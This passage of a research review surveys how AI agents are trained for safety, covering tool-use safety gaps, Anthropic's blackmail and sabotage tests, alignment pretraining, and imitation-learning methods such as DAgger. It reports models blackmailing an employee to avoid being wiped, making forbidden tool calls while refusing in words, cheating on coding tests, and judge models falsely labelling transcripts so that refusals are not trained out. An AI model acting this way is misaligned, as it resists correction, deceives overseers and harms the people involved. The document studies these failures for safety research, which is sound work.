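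Gupta and colleagues also examined the models' "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. This activity was weaker when tools were present in four of the five models, and weaker activity predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model then called no tool at all rather than making a safer call.

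Stronger models show a similar split between what they write and what they do. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found runs in which the model refused in words but made the forbidden call anyway. In one run, the model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while querying patient records and exporting a document. Even with an explicit safety instruction, 219 such runs remained across the six models. The benchmark scores the text the model writes after its last tool call, so in some of these runs the agent may have looked up the records and only then decided not to share them. Looking them up would still be a failure if the agent had no right to do so.

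### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional tests. In the best-known test, an AI agent reads company emails and learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe.

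Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the training for other abilities might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have had a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tool use.

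They also hypothesise that a model in such a gap falls back on habits from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a vast amount of text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. On this view, Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. If that is right, a language model's behaviour in situations the demonstrations don't cover depends on its pretraining data, which developers can change.

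In a test where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the scenario gave it a different, randomly chosen name. This suggests that part of its safety training applied only when it played the character called Claude. It still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, though, so the name can't fully explain the misbehaviour.

Misbehaviour also fell when the researchers trained a base model, one that has only been through pretraining, on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs behaving well, even though the stories weren't written to resemble the tests.

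They also argue that reinforcement learning can't be the cause, because alignment kept improving during it. But the runs they describe used only training environments aimed at harmlessness, which makes the runs weaker evidence about the rest of Claude 4's training. Training on coding, for example, could have taught the model to pursue a goal too single-mindedly.

### The same situations with better reasons

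Kutasov and colleagues tried to fill a gap in the demonstrations by training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios built like the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of these scenarios, in which the AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Training on them reduced the model's average rate of misbehaviour over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%.

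The researchers then kept the same situations but changed the responses. Claude wrote the new responses with extra instructions in its system prompt, for example to be open about what it was doing and to leave final decisions to humans. The researchers removed these instructions before training. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation more often, whereas the old ones tended to ignore the unethical option. With the best set of instructions, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and a larger dataset of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. The results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the drop from 15% to 3%.

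The coverage ratio C would be nearly the same for the plain dataset and the better one, because it counts only states. Both datasets contain the same sort of dilemma, and in both the assistant does nothing wrong. They differ in the written reasoning, which is part of a language model's action. In one of the better transcripts, the assistant notes that changing performance data would be falsifying records, and plans to object openly to the way its managers are judging it. A learner that copies this text gets practice at reaching the decision as well as an example of it. The reasoning was in the visible response because the researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking mode.

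Ten thousand demonstrations of the right choice in situations nearly identical to the test removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. This suggests that counting missing states may not be enough to close a gap.

### Advice, unused tools and training close to the test

The most efficient dataset did not resemble the tests. In it, Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, and the AI is not under threat and has no tools to misuse. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, suggests ways to speed up the approvals, and says the decision belongs with the people responsible for the grid.

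Training on three million tokens of this advice lowered misbehaviour as much as training on the 85-million-token set of dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which tests for many kinds of misbehaviour. On the strict definition, the advice data cover none of the states in the blackmail test, so the improvement must come from generalisation.

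Whether safe behaviour carried over depended heavily on the quality of the answers in the training data. In the last step of producing that data, Claude rewrote each answer to agree better with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

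The models trained on synthetic dilemmas did better on the test dilemmas, but Kutasov and colleagues report that this approach did not reduce misalignment on their held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such data, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training. Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. It does mean that a low rate of misbehaviour on a test is poor evidence about other situations if the training data include near-copies of that test.

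Another experiment added tools to reinforcement learning without giving the model any reason to use them. The original training environments mostly paired a harmful chat request with a short system prompt or none. The researchers kept the requests but added tool descriptions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. Mixing in these new versions made the model improve slightly but significantly faster on the tests. Because the tools and system prompts changed together, it isn't clear how much each contributed. Still, the model benefited without having to practise dangerous tool calls. Some of the safety gap between chat and tool use may therefore be superficial, with the model behaving less safely when the context doesn't look like its safety training.

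### Changing what a model falls back on

If situations that no demonstration covers bring out habits from pretraining, developers could try to improve those habits. Kutasov and colleagues wrote documents that discuss Claude's constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and combined them with stories about admirable AIs. Training on this mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These rates aren't comparable with the 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, because the models started from a base model with only light chat training. In a smaller model, the advantage lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

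Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a similar idea in a more controlled way. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI, and tested them on multiple-choice questions in which an AI can act well or, for example, deceive its developers to avoid being shut down. When about 1% of the training text described AIs making good choices in similar scenarios, the rate of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. On questions with no matching documents, it fell from 40% to 6%. After further training as a chat assistant, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate of bad choices on questions with matching documents was 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the model trained with the added text.

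That further training made the model with the added text slightly worse than before. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the assistant's safety examples, which were mostly about refusing toxic or dangerous requests, and the questions, which were about deception and power-seeking. Adding more safety data doesn't necessarily help if the data cover a different hazard from the one being tested.

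Answering a questionnaire is very different from acting well at step 40 of a task, and OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested how much of the effect persists in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, or about 340 million tokens. One version trained on documents about AIs making good choices, another on documents about AIs making bad ones, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same reasoning training, mainly on maths and code, with no safety training.

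On the multiple-choice questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. In chat, the version given good documents and the version given bad ones scored similarly on five of seven tests, and both did at least as well as the version given neither. When the models acted as agents, all three versions had about the same average score on tests for secret rule-breaking and for cheating on coding tasks that had no honest solution.

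On one of the seven chat tests, the version that had read about bad choices behaved better than the one that had read about good choices. OpenAI has no good explanation, but suggests that reading about alignment, whether through good or bad choices, may make the model more likely to notice failures. If so, the documents may have had some effect without giving the model better default behaviour.

These findings conflict with Anthropic's less than they seem to. The other exception among the seven tests was a blackmail scenario adapted from Anthropic's, where the good documents produced better behaviour than the bad ones. OpenAI found that the good documents didn't reduce cheating on code, but Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards it. The documents also differed, since Anthropic's described one named character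 and the reasons for its values, while OpenAI's described many fictional AIs in separate scenarios. Because OpenAI left out safety training, its experiment doesn't test whether the documents would make later safety training more effective.

### The argument that safety is harder to transfer

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that better training may not be enough, because the safe way to do a task can depend on the task in a more complicated way than the ordinary way does. They prove a version of this for linear control, where the state x is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that changes according to

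x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t.

Here u is the action and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The matrix A determines how much of the current state carries over to the next step. Each step has a cost of

xᵀQx + uᵀRu,

where the first term penalises being away from the target and the second penalises effort. The matrix Q defines the task by setting which deviations matter most, so a new task is a new Q.

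In this setting, the best action is a matrix K times the current state, so learning to perform any task means learning which K goes with which Q. The ordinary expert uses K_unsafe(Q), which minimises the expected cost under random disturbances. The safe expert uses K_safe(Q), which minimises the cost under the worst disturbances of a limited total size.

A Lipschitz constant measures how fast the answer can change as the task changes. It is the largest value, over all pairs of tasks, of

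‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖.

Suppose this constant is 2 for the ordinary expert and 20 for the safe one, and a new task is 0.1 away from the nearest training task. The right K for the new task could then differ from the K for that training task by up to 0.2 for the ordinary expert and up to 2 for the safe one. At the same distance, the nearest demonstration is therefore a much less reliable guide to safe behaviour than to ordinary behaviour.

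Under some technical conditions, Slutzky and colleagues prove that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe),

where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a state, and α is a number between 0 and 1. It measures how nearly A and B have their strongest effects in the same direction, and whether effort is cheapest in that direction too. The result assumes that the learner already knows the expert's K exactly for every training task, so more demonstrations of those tasks wouldn't help.

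In one set-up, ‖B‖ is 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ is 1 and α is 0.9, which makes the factor 0.243/‖A‖. If ‖A‖ is 0.05, the safe constant must be at least 4.9 times the ordinary one. If ‖A‖ is 0.35, the factor is 0.7, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that safety is harder. In numerical tests, however, the estimated constant was consistently larger for the safe expert, even in systems that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

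Shrinking ‖A‖ can make the factor arbitrarily large, but the factor grows because ordinary control becomes trivial. Safe control need not become any harder, so a large factor is weaker evidence about safety than it may seem. When ‖A‖ is small, a disturbance almost vanishes by the next step, and the ordinary expert does nearly the same thing whatever the task. The proof bounds the ordinary expert's Lipschitz constant by a quantity proportional to ‖A‖, while the corresponding limit for the safe expert doesn't shrink in the same way. The theorem also concerns resisting disturbances, not avoiding forbidden states, and uses the Lipschitz constant as a proxy for how hard the mapping is to learn.

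### Flying round obstacles and filling in forms

The experiments go beyond linear control. In each one, Slutzky and colleagues trained one learner to copy a safe teacher and another to copy a teacher that ignored safety. They then compared the two learners' errors on the training tasks and on new tasks.

In one experiment, a simulated quadcopter had to fly to a target within two seconds. The learners trained on flights to 30 targets and were tested on 10 new ones. One safe teacher avoided 25 cube-shaped no-fly zones, and another had learned to cope with pushes of up to 20% of the quadcopter's weight.

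The other experiment used a customer database like those sales teams keep. The researchers wrote 30 tasks, such as creating an account with a given name and phone number, and used 24 for training and 6 for testing. GPT-5.2 acted as both teachers and produced 270 trajectories in each role. The safe teacher had to follow extra rules, such as warning the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number with the wrong number of digits. The learner was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, which was never given the rules themselves.

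| Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear control, safe | 0.02% | 40.2% |
| Linear control, ordinary | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Quadcopter, avoids cubes | under 0.01% | 1.4% |
| Quadcopter, resists pushes | under 0.01% | 1.9% |
| Quadcopter, ordinary | under 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Database, safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Database, ordinary | 15.8% | 16.9% |

For linear control and the quadcopter, the error is the squared difference between the learner's action and the teacher's, relative to the size of the teacher's action. For the database, it is the share of actions that differ from the teacher's. In every case, the learners copied both kinds of teacher about equally well on familiar tasks, but were clearly worse at copying the safe one on new tasks.

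The quadcopter was at an unusual disadvantage because the learner couldn't sense the cubes. Its input contained only the aircraft's own state and the target, so although the cubes never moved, it could learn where they were only from the teacher's detours. If no training flight passed near a cube, the data contained no sign of it. A robot with a camera could at least see an obstacle in a new place. The missing input can't explain the whole result, though, because the learner did even worse at copying the teacher that resisted pushes, and those flights had no cubes.

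The database result is harder to interpret because an action counts as correct only if the learner's text matches the teacher's exactly, and the safe teacher's warnings are free text. A learner that gave the right warning in different words would be marked wrong. The safe teacher took 2,673 actions in its 270 trajectories, compared with 2,349 for the ordinary teacher. If the extra actions were mostly warnings, they made up about 12% of the actions the safe learner had to copy. Differences in wording on new tasks could therefore account for much of the nine-point rise in its error, though it may also have missed warnings altogether. Counting the missed warnings would distinguish between these explanations.

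The comparison measures the quadcopter and database errors in states from the teacher's own trajectories, and the linear-control errors in random states. The learners did not act for themselves, so the comparison measures a gap between tasks and doesn't show how a learner would perform in states it reaches through its own mistakes. It also doesn't give a rate of unsafe actions, since a quadcopter that departs from its teacher by 1.4% might avoid every cube or hit one.

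### Asking first

Some safe behaviour hardly depends on the task. An agent that always stops to ask responds the same way to every problem, so its Lipschitz constant, in the terms of the linear-control result, is zero. A learner can learn this behaviour from a few tasks and apply it to all the others, but it will get less done.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found a similar result on ToolEmu. This benchmark has 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the results of the agent's tool calls. Most of the requests are legitimate, but an agent could cause harm in carrying them out. In one, a user asks the agent to give a patient "a larger dosage" of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying how much. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After the training, it asked the user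 for the dose.

Plaut trained four open models on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. The training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model two attempts at the same task and makes the better one more likely. All four models scored poorly on safety before this training, even though their developers had already given them safety training. DPO made them much safer on the unseen tasks.

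Plaut then trained the safer models again, this time to be helpful, and measured how much of the improvement remained:

persistence = [safety(S then H) − safety(H only)] / [safety(S only) − safety(H only)],

where S is safety training and H is helpfulness training. Suppose that on ToolEmu's scale from 0 to 3, a model scores 1.0 after helpfulness training alone and 2.0 after safety training alone. If it scores 1.84 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, its persistence is 84%. That was also the average in the experiment. In the opposite order, only about 4% to 11% of the gain in helpfulness survived the safety training. One explanation that Plaut has not ruled out is that the helpfulness training was simply weak.

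Models that became safer also tended to become less helpful, with a strong negative correlation between the two changes across all the training runs (R² = 0.77). The training data included agents that were both safe and helpful, for example by looking up the missing information and then acting on it. The trained models did not learn to do this, even when the training rewarded safety and helpfulness together. That strategy may have been harder to learn because it depends much more on the details of each task, though Plaut also had fewer suitable pairs for the combined training.

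Safety can carry over to new tools without an agent simply stopping more often, at least when the hazard stays the same. Dai and colleagues trained agents to resist attacks that split a harmful task over several requests. All the training data came from 55 tasks in a file system. They then tested the agents against the same kind of attack in eight other settings, including a database, a web shop and a code repository. Attacks on unmodified agents succeeded between 41.0% and 63.4% of the time, depending on the model. An earlier defence, set up with the same 55 tasks, reduced this to between 15.9% and 33.6%, and their own method did better than that defence in nearly every setting.

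### How far the two sides disagree

Kutasov and colleagues' blackmail test and Slutzky and colleagues' quadcopter test mostly measure different gaps. In the blackmail test, the training data lack the setting, but the model has already learned from chat not to threaten people. Teaching it the reasons can be enough for it to apply this in the new setting. In the quadcopter test, the learner has to work out a new sequence of movements for every target, which no general principle would supply.

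The measures also differ. Anthropic counts how often a model does something clearly wrong, so many different responses would pass. Slutzky and colleagues count every departure from one teacher, including harmless ones. A model could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Model size probably matters too, since Claude Sonnet 4 starts with a great deal of knowledge about ethics and offices, Llama 3.2 1B starts with far less, and the quadcopter's network starts with none.

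They do disagree about what to expect from more safety training. Slutzky and colleagues doubt that training on more of the same tasks will be enough, and suggest looking for ways to represent tasks that make the safe action easier to predict. Anthropic's results with reasons and advice could be an example. A threat to expose an affair and a falsified performance record differ in most details, but both can be described as ways of reaching a goal by wronging someone. Under that description they call for the same response, so a demonstration of one can help with the other.

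Reasons can also carry over to situations where they support the wrong action. Anthropic has used these methods in every Claude model since Opus 4.5, which never resorted to blackmail in the original tests. But passing those tests is now weak evidence of safe behaviour, because *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that current models from all four vendors it tested refuse the published scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) therefore searched for new failures and found one in which Claude was judging other models' behaviour.

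Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview judged transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. They had to label whether the model had complied, and the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 85.6%. When told that the opposite label would have that effect, the rates fell to 3.3% and 16.7%. In some cases, the judges acknowledged the refusal in their written reasoning and then chose the false label to protect it.

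Lynch and colleagues chose these transcripts because they involve values that Claude tends to defend, so the rates don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to give a label. The study also doesn't show that training on ethical reasoning caused the behaviour. But the judges applied a moral concern where they should have labelled honestly or declined, and more examples of ethical reasoning would not obviously correct that. It might help to add examples of a judge that disagrees with how its labels will be used but still refuses to falsify them.

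In long tasks, an agent has to both avoid unsafe actions and deal with situations that have already gone wrong. When the office agent reaches the locked folder, a general rule against using other people's passwords is enough for it to know what not to do. If it has already used the password, it also has to work out which files it changed, which of those changes it can reverse, and whom to tell. The robot arm can stop whenever it is unsure, but if a mug is slipping from its gripper, stopping may break the glass.

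## How does training on a model's own rollouts widen coverage?

If an expert never uses the administrator's password, its demonstrations don't show what to do after using it. The learner may well use the password, and someone can then ask the expert how to continue from there. DAgger (dataset aggregation) repeats this procedure until the training data contain the situations that the learner's own actions lead to.

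### The DAgger algorithm

Ross and colleagues train a first learner by behaviour cloning. Every later round has four steps:

1. The expert and the learner share control of some new runs. At each step the expert acts with probability β, and otherwise the learner acts.
2. The expert gives the right action for every state in those runs, including the states in which the learner acted.
3. The new pairs of states and actions join the data from all earlier rounds.
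4. A new learner trains on the whole collection, and β falls before the next round.

After the last round, the developers keep whichever learner did best in validation.

The learner's mistakes affect which states appear in the data, but the training targets are always the expert's actions. If the office agent uses the password at step 40, the target for that step is still to ask the folder's owner, and the target for step 41, with the password already used, is to stop and tell the user.

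Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, training a simple steering controller to copy a person's driving. With behaviour cloning, more laps of data did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the behaviour-cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from further away. DAgger's players ran into the same obstacles, but the expert showed which actions to take there, and later players learned to get free. Leaving the expert some control helped slightly. Players travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage when β, the expert's share of control, halved each round, and 2,980 when the learner took full control from the second round. Ross and colleagues suggest that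 a learner given full control too early fills the data with repeated examples of the same stuck position.

### A bound that grows in proportion to T

Let ε now be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the learner itself reaches. As before, u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

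In a run where the learner controls the first few steps and the expert controls the rest, giving the learner one more step changes the cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, and then by at most u. Letting the learner control all T steps therefore adds at most uTε on average.

This inequality holds for any learner, however it was trained. DAgger's contribution is a way to find one whose ε is small in its own states. If a learner keeps making mistakes somewhere, those states enter the data with the right answers, and later learners have to fit them. Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly uT rounds, at least one of the learners satisfies

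J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant,

where ε_N is the lowest average error that any single available policy could achieve over the states from all N rounds. The constant does not grow with T.

With ε_N = 0.01, T = 50 and u = 1, the middle term is 0.5, whereas the εT² bound for behaviour cloning is 25. If a wrong action can raise the total penalty by up to 5 (u = 5), the term rises to 2.5. If it can spoil all 50 steps (u = 50), as permanent harm might, the term reaches 25 and DAgger's guarantee is no better than behaviour cloning's.

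The two values of ε also apply to different states. The expert may be harder to imitate in the messier states the learner reaches than along the expert's own path, and an error of 0.03 in those states would raise the 0.5 to 1.5.

The proof also requires that the expert's share of control shrink quickly enough and that the training loss be bounded and strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The convexity condition fits the linear controllers in these experiments but not neural networks. The figure of uT rounds also assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds the proof requires grows with T².

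### Handing over to the expert partway through

With language-model agents, it can be hard to check the expert's advice. Unit tests can be used to check a finished bug fix, but not a single action suggested at turn 20. Lauffer and colleagues therefore use on-policy expert corrections, in which the learner starts a task and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and finishes it. In one run, the learner spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and the expert then found and fixed it.

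Lauffer and colleagues discard runs that fail the tests or in which an agent repeats itself. They keep the learner's turns in the context but mask them from the training loss, so the model trains only on the expert's turns. DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply to this method, because the expert's actions produce the states after the handover.

The learners were two models already trained on full demonstrations. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 20.8%. A published model from the same base, trained only on full demonstrations, solved 15.2%, but it had about 5,000 training examples, compared with nearly 9,000 for the new model.

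The comparison is fairer for the 32-billion-parameter learner, which began at 31.2%. Training on 3,000 more full demonstrations raised it to 36.0%. A mix of 961 corrections and 961 full demonstrations raised it to 39.0% with fewer examples, and increasing the full demonstrations to 2,000 gave 40.0%. In early experiments, a mix worked better than either kind of data alone. The learner still needs examples of tasks in which nothing has gone wrong.

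Later expert takeovers seemed to help slightly more, but the difference could easily be chance. Lauffer and colleagues made three training sets, each with 372 corrections and 372 full demonstrations, that differed in when the expert took over. The trained model fixed 31% of bugs with takeovers in turns 0–6, 32.4% with takeovers in turns 7–15 and 32.6% with takeovers in turns 16–30, a spread of eight bugs out of 500. One would expect later takeovers to help more if they supply states that full demonstrations lack.

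Masking the model's own turns, so that it trained only on the expert's, mattered much more. Without masking, the larger model's score fell from 40% to 31.8%, about where it had started. The smaller model scored the same either way. Removing repetitive runs also mattered. They made up less than 4% of the larger model's data, but it scored 36.4% when they were left in.

Masking could also preserve the kind of recovery that the filter in *AgentDoG 1.5* discards. If the office agent used the password and an expert took over to reverse the changes, masking could drop the agent's actions and keep the expert's. But the expert would need to recognise the problem. Lauffer and colleagues don't tell it that another model took the earlier actions, so it may carry on as if it had chosen to use the password itself.

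### Alternating turns

Li and colleagues, in *Revisiting DAgger*, stay closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, they choose at random whether the expert or the learner acts, and the expert acts less often as training proceeds.

They trained learners with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on 2,338 software tasks, using a 30-billion-parameter expert. The table shows the share of bugs each fixed on 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The other 34 tasks would not build on their system.

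| Training | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner first, then expert | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Alternating turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The lead over on-policy distillation is about 18 tasks for the smaller learner and 17 for the larger one. Chance could explain part of either lead, though it is encouraging that the lead appears for both learners. The comparison with reinforcement learning is weaker because that method trained on only 293 tasks. The "learner first, then expert" method resembles Lauffer and colleagues' corrections, except that the expert also labels the learner's turns.

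Li and colleagues also tested whether alternating turns reduces covariate shift. They ran the 4B learner on 100 tasks and measured how much its token probabilities differed from the expert's in contexts the learner had reached. With behaviour cloning, this difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With alternating turns, it stayed near 0.10.

One would expect this rise if, with more cloning, the learner improved on the expert's path but got worse elsewhere. The test is useful because it estimates error in the learner's own states, the kind of error that DAgger's bound depends on. But it averages over all tokens, so a rare but serious disagreement would barely affect the result.

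### Scoring the learner's own actions

In on-policy distillation, the expert scores each token of the learner's own runs by the probability that it would have given that token itself. The learner trains to minimise

L = average over the learner's runs of Σ_t KL(π_learner(· | s_t) ‖ π_expert(· | s_t)),

where the sum covers every step and

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) ln[p(a) / q(a)].

Researchers call this the reverse KL divergence because it uses the learner's probabilities as weights. It mainly penalises actions that the learner often takes and the expert rarely would. Li and colleagues' test of covariate shift uses the same measure.

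Suppose the learner reaches the locked folder and is equally likely to use the password or ask the owner, while the expert would ask 99% of the time. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.6. If the learner's chance of using the password drops to 10%, the divergence falls to about 0.14.

In on-policy distillation, developers often score only the tokens the learner wrote. Each token's score is ln π_expert − ln π_learner, and training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If each action were a single token, using the password would score −3.9 and asking the owner +0.7. If the learner never asks the owner, there is no such action to score, whereas in DAgger the expert would write out the missing action. On-policy distillation also needs the expert's probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold,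 while DAgger can work from the expert's text alone.

Generating new runs throughout training takes a lot of compute, so some developers collect the learner's runs and the expert's scores once and reuse them. Researchers call this offline on-policy distillation. The learner changes during training but the saved states don't, so they cover its early behaviour better than its later behaviour.

| Method | Who chooses the states | Who supplies the labels |
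|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Expert | Expert |
| Reinforcement learning | Learner | Learner, weighted by reward |
| DAgger, including alternating turns | Both, with the expert's share falling | Expert, in every state |
| On-policy expert corrections | Learner up to a random turn, then expert | Expert, after the handover only |
| On-policy distillation | Learner | Learner, with a score from the expert for each token |
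| Offline on-policy distillation | A saved earlier version of the learner | The saved learner, with stored scores from the expert |

### When the expert advises badly

All the methods that use the learner's states rely on the expert's advice in situations the expert would never have entered, where that advice may be poor. Several 2026 studies examine this problem in on-policy distillation.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, found that the expert assigned decreasing probability to the learner's words over the course of a run, and that another 100 training steps barely reduced the effect. They conclude that the expert becomes less reliable in later turns. That may be true, but a good expert should also assign low probability to the learner's mistakes, so a low probability can equally be a sign of good advice.

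*Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (Gui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern on 456 retail tasks for tool-using agents. The probability that the expert gave to the learner's words hardly changed over the first 13 turns. In failed runs, it dropped at the learner's first wrong action and stayed lower, though the effect was small. The two results may be compatible. If the drop comes with the first mistake, and more runs contain a mistake by each later turn, the average over many runs will fall gradually.

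Their remedies have opposite effects on coverage. Li, Zheng and colleagues had the expert take every turn at first, then reduced its share to zero over the first 80% of training. Across three sets of simulated household, science and shopping tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter learner trained this way succeeded 19.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% after ordinary on-policy distillation.

This worked only when the expert's share fell. When it stayed at 25%, the learner succeeded 16.1% of the time. When it stayed at 75%, the learner succeeded only 14.8% of the time, even though its score for partial progress went up. Li, Zheng and colleagues think that a learner with constant help never spends long enough in its own runs to learn to recover.

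Gui and colleagues instead stop a run soon after the expert's probabilities drop sharply, and start the next attempt from a saved stretch of correct turns. On the retail tasks, this method performed as well as ordinary distillation and was 3.7 times as fast. But the resulting data contain the mistake and little of what follows it. The office agent would learn not to use the password, but it wouldn't learn what to do if it had already used it.

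Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, put the dilemma into a bound. The gap between the actual training objective and an ideal one is at most the sum, over the steps of a run, of

2B × TV(d_learner, d_data) + average error in the expert's advice over d_data.

Here B is the largest possible loss at one step. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of states. Training on the learner's own states makes the first term zero but may increase the second.

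For example, let B be 1, and suppose that at some step the advice is off by 0.05 in the expert's own states and by 0.5 in the learner's. Training on the learner's states then gives a bound of 0.5 for that step. Training on the expert's states gives 0.25 if the two state distributions differ by 0.1, and 0.85 if they differ by 0.4. Both kinds of error tend to grow over a run, so we can't tell from the bound alone which states to use at step 40.

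Liao and colleagues replay the expert's recorded history up to some turn, let the learner write that one turn, and have the expert score it. They choose early turns more often. The method did better than ordinary on-policy distillation on maths problems when the expert was much stronger than the learner, and about the same on search tasks. It needed no tool calls during training. The preference for early turns is a drawback for long tasks. If each turn came up 90% as often as the one before, turn 40 would come up about one-sixtieth as often as turn 1.

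In *SAGE-OPD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the expert sees the result of each turn before judging whether the turn needs correcting. Failed tool calls always get a full correction. The method also gives less weight to turns where the expert's own predictions are uncertain. It improved success in unfamiliar household simulations by up to 13.3% relative to ordinary distillation. But a confident expert can still give bad advice. Using the password also would not register as a failed call, so it would be corrected only if the expert objected to it.

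Measuring how often experts mislead is difficult. In *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged the token scores over each solution to a maths problem and compared the average with whether the answer was right. The two conflicted in 48.6% of solutions for one pair of models and 68.2% for another.

These figures probably overstate the problem. About 94% of the averages for the first pair were negative, so at most about 6% of solutions were wrong answers with positive scores. At least 43 of the 48.6 percentage points therefore come from right answers with negative scores. Even a perfect expert would give some right answers negative scores, because the expected score of a learner's token is negative wherever the two models' probabilities differ.

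Removing the conflicting solutions still raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter learner from 44.3% to 49.4%. But in *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the same filter did worse than ordinary distillation on five of six maths results. They argue that an expert can fail a problem and still give useful advice on parts of the learner's attempt. Both studies concern maths and code problems that a model answers in a single response, so neither measures how often an expert misleads an agent many turns into a task.

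### Applying these methods to safety

All these experiments measure task success, such as bugs fixed or right answers, and none measures how often a trained agent does harm. The closest measure is of a kart's falls in a video game.

As with behaviour cloning, better coverage of states does not correct the expert's behaviour. If the expert would use the password at the locked folder, DAgger will add that action to the training data in every round.

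The learner's runs also contain only the hazards present in its training environment. The software agents, for example, worked in isolated copies of codebases, where an agent could complete thousands of runs without coming across a colleague's private folder or a password it had no right to use.

Even when the hazard is present, the learner may rarely encounter it. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the learner's steps is safety-critical and each run lasts 50 steps. One pass through Li and colleagues' 2,338 tasks would then produce about 117,000 states, of which about 12 would be safety-critical. Although the learner would have so few critical examples to learn from, the coverage ratio C could still be close to 1, because the data match what the learner does.

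The learner also has to make its mistakes before the expert can correct them. The office agent can make them on a copy of the drive, but a robot arm may break real glasses. This is partly why some versions of DAgger let a person take over when a run starts to look dangerous.

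## How are language-model agents taught safety from their own failures?

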